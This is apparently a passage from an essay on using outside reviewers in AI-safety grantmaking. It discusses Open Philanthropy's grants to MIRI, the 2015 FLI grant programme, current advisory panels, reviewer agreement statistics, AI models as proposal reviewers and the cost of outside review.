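Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the larger grant. It thought one could argue for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values, the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, and how closely MIRI shared its values, particularly those of effective altruism. A funder worried about insularity might be more cautious about that last reason.

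In this case, following only the academics' advice could have narrowed the range of ideas funded. They disliked much of MIRI's unusual research, while Open Philanthropy's staff funded it partly because they wanted some researchers to study how standard approaches might go wrong. Outside reviewers can give a funder a different outlook, but they may still prefer work that resembles their own field.

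The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support for MIRI at $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. Its advisors' views, on balance, still left it sceptical. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

Relying on one enthusiastic reviewer makes sense for a funder looking for hits, but the more reviewers it asks, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast even for weak work. If eight reviewers each independently had a 10% chance of loving a weak result, there would be a 57% chance that at least one loved it. The researcher in 2017 was also only partly an outsider. Open Philanthropy valued the review because the researcher was interested in AI safety, had a strong reputation in machine learning, and was rated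 outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisors.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third grant, of $2.65 million over two years. The outside academics had helped to shape the first grant, but Open Philanthropy set the size of this one by combining the judgements of its own committee for effective altruism support.

Later events support the advisors' doubts about relevance more than the academics' doubts about quality. In June 2024, after rapid advances in AI, largely through deep learning, MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team because two of MIRI's leaders had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI still praised the team's research. The draft that got very mixed reviews when Open Philanthropy sent it out in 2016 also seems to have led to a journal article, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). MIRI reported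 in the same update that research begun in 2017 had largely failed, but the 2016 reviewers hadn't assessed it.

MIRI (2024) thinks the whole field of alignment research is very unlikely to progress quickly enough, so its pessimism also applies to the approaches that the advisors preferred. MIRI's change of mind therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy should have funded someone else.

### The peer-reviewed grants of 2015

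The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, had given outside experts a larger role a year earlier. Its call for proposals was the first part of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes it as the first peer-reviewed grants programme for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial.

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, publicised the call, so it could reach researchers with no contacts in AI safety. Applicants sent 300 to 1,000 words, a draft budget and a CV by March 1. The programme received about 300 applications for around $100 million in total. After expert review, the Future of Life Institute (2015) invited roughly the top quarter to submit full proposals.

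*And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced on July 1 that 37 teams would receive about $7 million over three years, though the institute later put the total at $6.5 million. About 12% of applicants won grants, or roughly half of those who reached the second stage. The winners included the researcher leading a follow-up to the proof-checking paper that an outsider praised in 2016. Two separate expert reviews therefore favoured the same line of work, although Soares reported in 2016 that the follow-up was going slowly.

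The process wasn't fully separate from the field's other funders. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, worked closely with the institute while proposals were arriving and under review. Its technical advisors told it that some applicants were worried about who was on the review panel, and a staff member passed this on to the institute. This probably helped, but it also meant some complaints reached the organisers through another funder's contacts.

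Open Philanthropy believed the programme had made AI safety research seem more legitimate and had encouraged AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on it. But Open Philanthropy co-funded the programme, so it wasn't a neutral judge. The open call may also deserve more of the credit than the reviewers, since reviewers can't choose people who never apply.

### Who advises funders now?

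UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest current example of a large open competition. As a government body, UK AISI is more distant from the field's philanthropists than a typical private fund is. But the project's pool of over £27 million includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, according to Manifund. The backers haven't published how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell how much the project depends on AI companies.

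Schmidt Sciences made 27 AI safety grants in 2025 and has only about two full-time staff for this work, by Manifund's estimate. Its advisory board includes people linked to other AI safety funders. These advisers may know which projects already have money and which have disappointed earlier donors, but they are less likely to notice a mistake that all the funders are making.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Advisory Organizations Panel shows what can go wrong when an outside group's role is unclear. The fund's operator at first suggested that panel members could veto disputed grants, but they could only give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion. The operator's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the funding round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund didn't go ahead.

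Of the four publicly named panel members, three (the Center for AI Safety, CHAI and FAR AI) work in the field. FAR AI also has a financial tie to the fund, which recommended money for it in 2025. The fourth, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a technology policy think tank and may have a more distinct outlook. All four may have given good advice, but a group can sway a decision without a vote, and applicants can't answer objections they haven't seen. The operator could publish the panel's members and role before the next round, and send applicants a summary of any objections.

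A commenter on Muehlhauser's recruiting post pointed out that part-time outside reviewers are standard in other kinds of grantmaking. He gave the example of space technology, where some applications run to 75 pages and require specialist knowledge. He also noted that truly independent AI specialists may be harder to find. Julian Hazell replied in June 2026 that funders seemed to require less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, so the field may be moving toward less scrutiny.

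### How much do reviewers agree?

Reviewers with no ties to an applicant can still disagree widely about an application. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 medical researchers assessed 25 applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no more alike than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the result is more relevant to choosing among good applications than to screening out bad ones.

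A funder can reduce this noise by averaging several reviews, but three may not be enough. If any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *c*, the average scores of two separate panels of *k* reviewers have this correlation:

*kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

At the journal *PLOS ONE*, *c* was about 0.19. At that level, the average scores of two three-person panels would have a correlation of only 0.41, rising to 0.70 for two ten-person panels. If a funder replaced its three reviewers with three equally good ones, many borderline applicants would get a different decision.

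The MIRI reviews show that experts can reach the same verdict for conflicting reasons. Both outsiders disliked the paper on delayed computations. One thought a suitable expert could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and might need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. One listed earlier research on delayed feedback, including work that allowed unbounded delays, while the other knew of no earlier paper on them. A funder that saw only two low scores would not have known to check these disagreements.

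### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read hundreds of applications quickly and has no personal ties to the applicants. But it doesn't yet seem good at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

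Random guessing would get 46 of the 92 pairs right on average, and the best model got about 55. A model that only guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models' progress in other areas evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement about research proposals.

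Even a model that matched the experts perfectly could reproduce their shared priors, because the test uses their labels as the right answers. The model might also make the same mistake on every application of a certain type, and running it again would do little to reveal the problem.

AI companies also build the leading models. If a funder asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to assess a proposal to audit Anthropic, the company would have a financial interest in the result, even if nobody there had tried to influence the answer. The funder could use models from several companies and avoid having any model review proposals about the company that made it. It could also replace only the company's name in a proposal and check whether the score changes.

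For now, models are better used to look for faults that a person can verify, such as a missing reference or a mistake in a proof. The academics were especially useful for this in 2016. An evaluator can check a false alarm and dismiss it, whereas a low score for "importance" gives her nothing specific to check.

### What would outside review cost?

The $1 million grantmaking.ai round had 438 applications left after screening. Getting three outside reviews of each, at two hours per review, would have taken 2,628 hours. Finishing within the planned 15 days would have required 22 reviewers working eight hours a day, or 263 reviewers if each could spare only ten hours in total.

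The table assumes that specialists charge $100 an hour and that a reviewer has a close tie to the applicant in a third of the 91 endorsed applications.

| Which applications get three outside reviews | Number | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those left after screening | 438 | 2,628 | $262,800 |
| All those endorsed | 91 | 546 | $54,600 |
| Endorsed applications with a close tie | 30 | 180 | $18,000 |
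| A random sample, after the round | 50 | 300 | $30,000 |

Outside review of all 438 applications would cost over a quarter of the round's budget, or nearly nine average grants. Reviewing only conflicted applications costs far less and directly addresses favouritism. However, it depends on evaluators disclosing their ties, and it doesn't help applicants the evaluators don't know and have already rejected.

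A later audit could help with that. The organisers could draw 25 endorsed and 25 rejected applications at random and ask outsiders to assess them without telling them the original decisions. Even if the outsiders agreed with all 25 rejections, by the usual statistical standards they might still disagree with up to 11% of all rejections, or about 39 of 347. A small audit can therefore detect a serious problem but can't rule out a modest one. It wouldn't delay any grants, and evaluators who expect an audit might choose more carefully.

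Outside review costs very little compared with a large grant. Ten outsiders who were each paid $100 an hour to spend 20 hours on a $20 million proposal would cost $20,000, or 0.1% of the grant. Coefficient Giving could afford this for its biggest grants, including those where its own evaluators found the founder. The outsiders wouldn't make the search for a founder fairer, but they could tell the funder if the plan had a serious flaw.

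### Delay, secrecy and reviewers who reject the premises

Outside review can be slow. The 2015 programme took four months from its first deadline to its announcement, although that included time for applicants to write full proposals. Four months could be too long for a researcher whose salary is about to run out, or for a project that responds to a bill before Congress. A funder could give such applicants a small grant immediately and send the larger request out for review. It could also recruit reviewers before the round opens and pay them to be available.

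Some proposals aren't safe to share widely because they may describe a way to make AI more dangerous or reveal a political strategy to its opponents. An outside reviewer may also be a competitor. One academic who reviewed MIRI's work disclosed that they were researching a related topic, and such overlap is hard to avoid when a funder wants expertise. Confidentiality agreements would help, but the most sensitive proposals may need a few trusted reviewers who aren't fully independent.

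Anonymity lets a reviewer criticise an academic's paper without making an enemy, but it also prevents the public from checking who the reviewer is connected to. A funder could keep the reviewer's name private and publish a short description of their ties.

An outside reviewer who thinks AI poses no serious danger may give every proposal a low score. This does little harm if she scores all of them, since the ranking stays almost the same. But suppose the funder sends her only the applications from evaluators' friends, and she gives a 2 out of 5 to good proposals that evaluators would usually give a 4. Those applicants would lose out because they know an evaluator. She should also score some applications without conflicts of interest, so that the funder can compare each of her scores with her average.

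Open Philanthropy avoided much of this problem in 2016 by asking the academics about the quality of the work and having its advisors judge how relevant the work was to AI risk. That division makes sense for individual grants, but it leaves the funder's assumptions untested. To test them, a funder could pay a few well-informed sceptics to criticise its overall strategy each year and publish its reply. This would take much less of the sceptics' time than scoring hundreds of applications, and would make better use of their disagreement.
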